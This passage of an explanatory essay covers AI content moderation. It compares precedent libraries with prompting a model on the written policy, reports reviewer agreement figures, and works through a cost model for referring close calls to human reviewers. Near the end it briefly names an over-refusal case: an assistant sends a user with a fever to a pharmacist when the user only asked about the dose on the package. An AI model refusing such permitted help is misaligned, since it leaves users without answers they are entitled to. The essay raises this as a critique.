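A revision of the platform's policy changed the correct label of 20 percent of the posts in the collection. After Lu and colleagues updated the library, average precision fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 percent and recall from 83.9 to 82.8 percent. A model trained on labels fell from about 77 to 65 percent on both measures. A model that simply received the policy as a prompt scored about 50 percent before the change and 46 percent after.

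This is strong evidence that many precedents can convey a vague standard better than its text does. The comparison after the change is less fair, because the library received new labels for the affected cases and the trained model seems to have received none. Someone has to decide those cases again, perhaps 8,000 if they were spread evenly. Lu and colleagues do not report how many posts the system passed to people, and its task is easier if it can leave out unfamiliar posts.

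A handful of precedents is much less useful. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten decided posts for each type of violation instead of Bluesky's detailed rules. When the posts were typical examples, Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the rules (an F1 score of 0.59 instead of 0.60), but it cost 2.7 times as much. Several other models did worse than with the rules.

Choosing the violations most similar to the new post made results worse still, because the models flagged too much. This probably happened because the similar examples were all violations, while the harmless examples were a fixed set of posts from organizations such as news outlets and universities. A model judging the runner's post would have received many removed posts about painkillers and no permitted ones. Lu and colleagues similarly recommend balancing the labels in a library.

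A court follows an earlier case for its reasons, and a later court can explain why those reasons don't apply. Xiaohongshu's system stores the reasons for each decision but doesn't use them in the vote. If the forum had removed several posts about ibuprofen because the writers were advising children, those cases might still count against the runner.

### Sending close calls to a person

The third remedy is to let the model handle clear posts and refer the rest to a human reviewer. The threshold rule can be extended to show which posts are worth the expense. Let r be the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. As before, p is the probability of a violation, C_FP the cost of removing a permitted post and C_FN the cost of leaving a violation up. Referral is the cheapest choice when r is less than both (1 − p) × C_FP and p × C_FN, which means when

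r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP.

Suppose that removing a harmless post costs $2, leaving dangerous advice up costs $18, and a review costs $1. Without reviewers, the forum should remove any post with more than a 10 percent chance of a violation. With reviewers, it should leave up posts below about 6 percent, remove those above 50 percent and send the rest to a human reviewer. The runner's post, at perhaps 30 percent, would be reviewed instead of removed automatically.

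Reviewers also make mistakes, however, and on close calls it may be unclear which decision is right. Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their team judge which of two models had decided better on posts where the models disagreed. Agreement between the two people was low, with a kappa of 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, they preferred the same decision in just 40 percent of cases. Neither was a professional moderator, but when a post goes to a single reviewer, the outcome may still depend on who that reviewer is. If reviewers' mistakes add 50 cents to the average cost of a review, the range worth referring shrinks to between 8 and 25 percent, and the runner's post is again removed automatically.

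The forum also needs a way to recognize close calls. It could run several models and refer the posts on which they disagree to a person, since disagreement in the stress test was often a sign of unclear principles. Referring a post whenever a single model dissents would send too many to people. For 20 of the 56 principles that He and colleagues tested, this rule would have referred more than half of the conversations. At a forum with a million posts a day, reviewing even 2 percent at two minutes each would take about 670 hours a day, or more than 80 full-time reviewers.

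Referral is even harder for an assistant in conversation, because someone with a fever at night wants an immediate answer. The assistant can tell the user to ask a pharmacist at no cost to the developer, but this is another over-refusal if the user only asked about the dose on the package.

A reviewer's decision can also go into the library of cases, so that the next similar post doesn't need a person. This applies a reviewer's careful work to many posts, but it also repeats careless decisions, as happened with the police cartoon in Meta's image bank.
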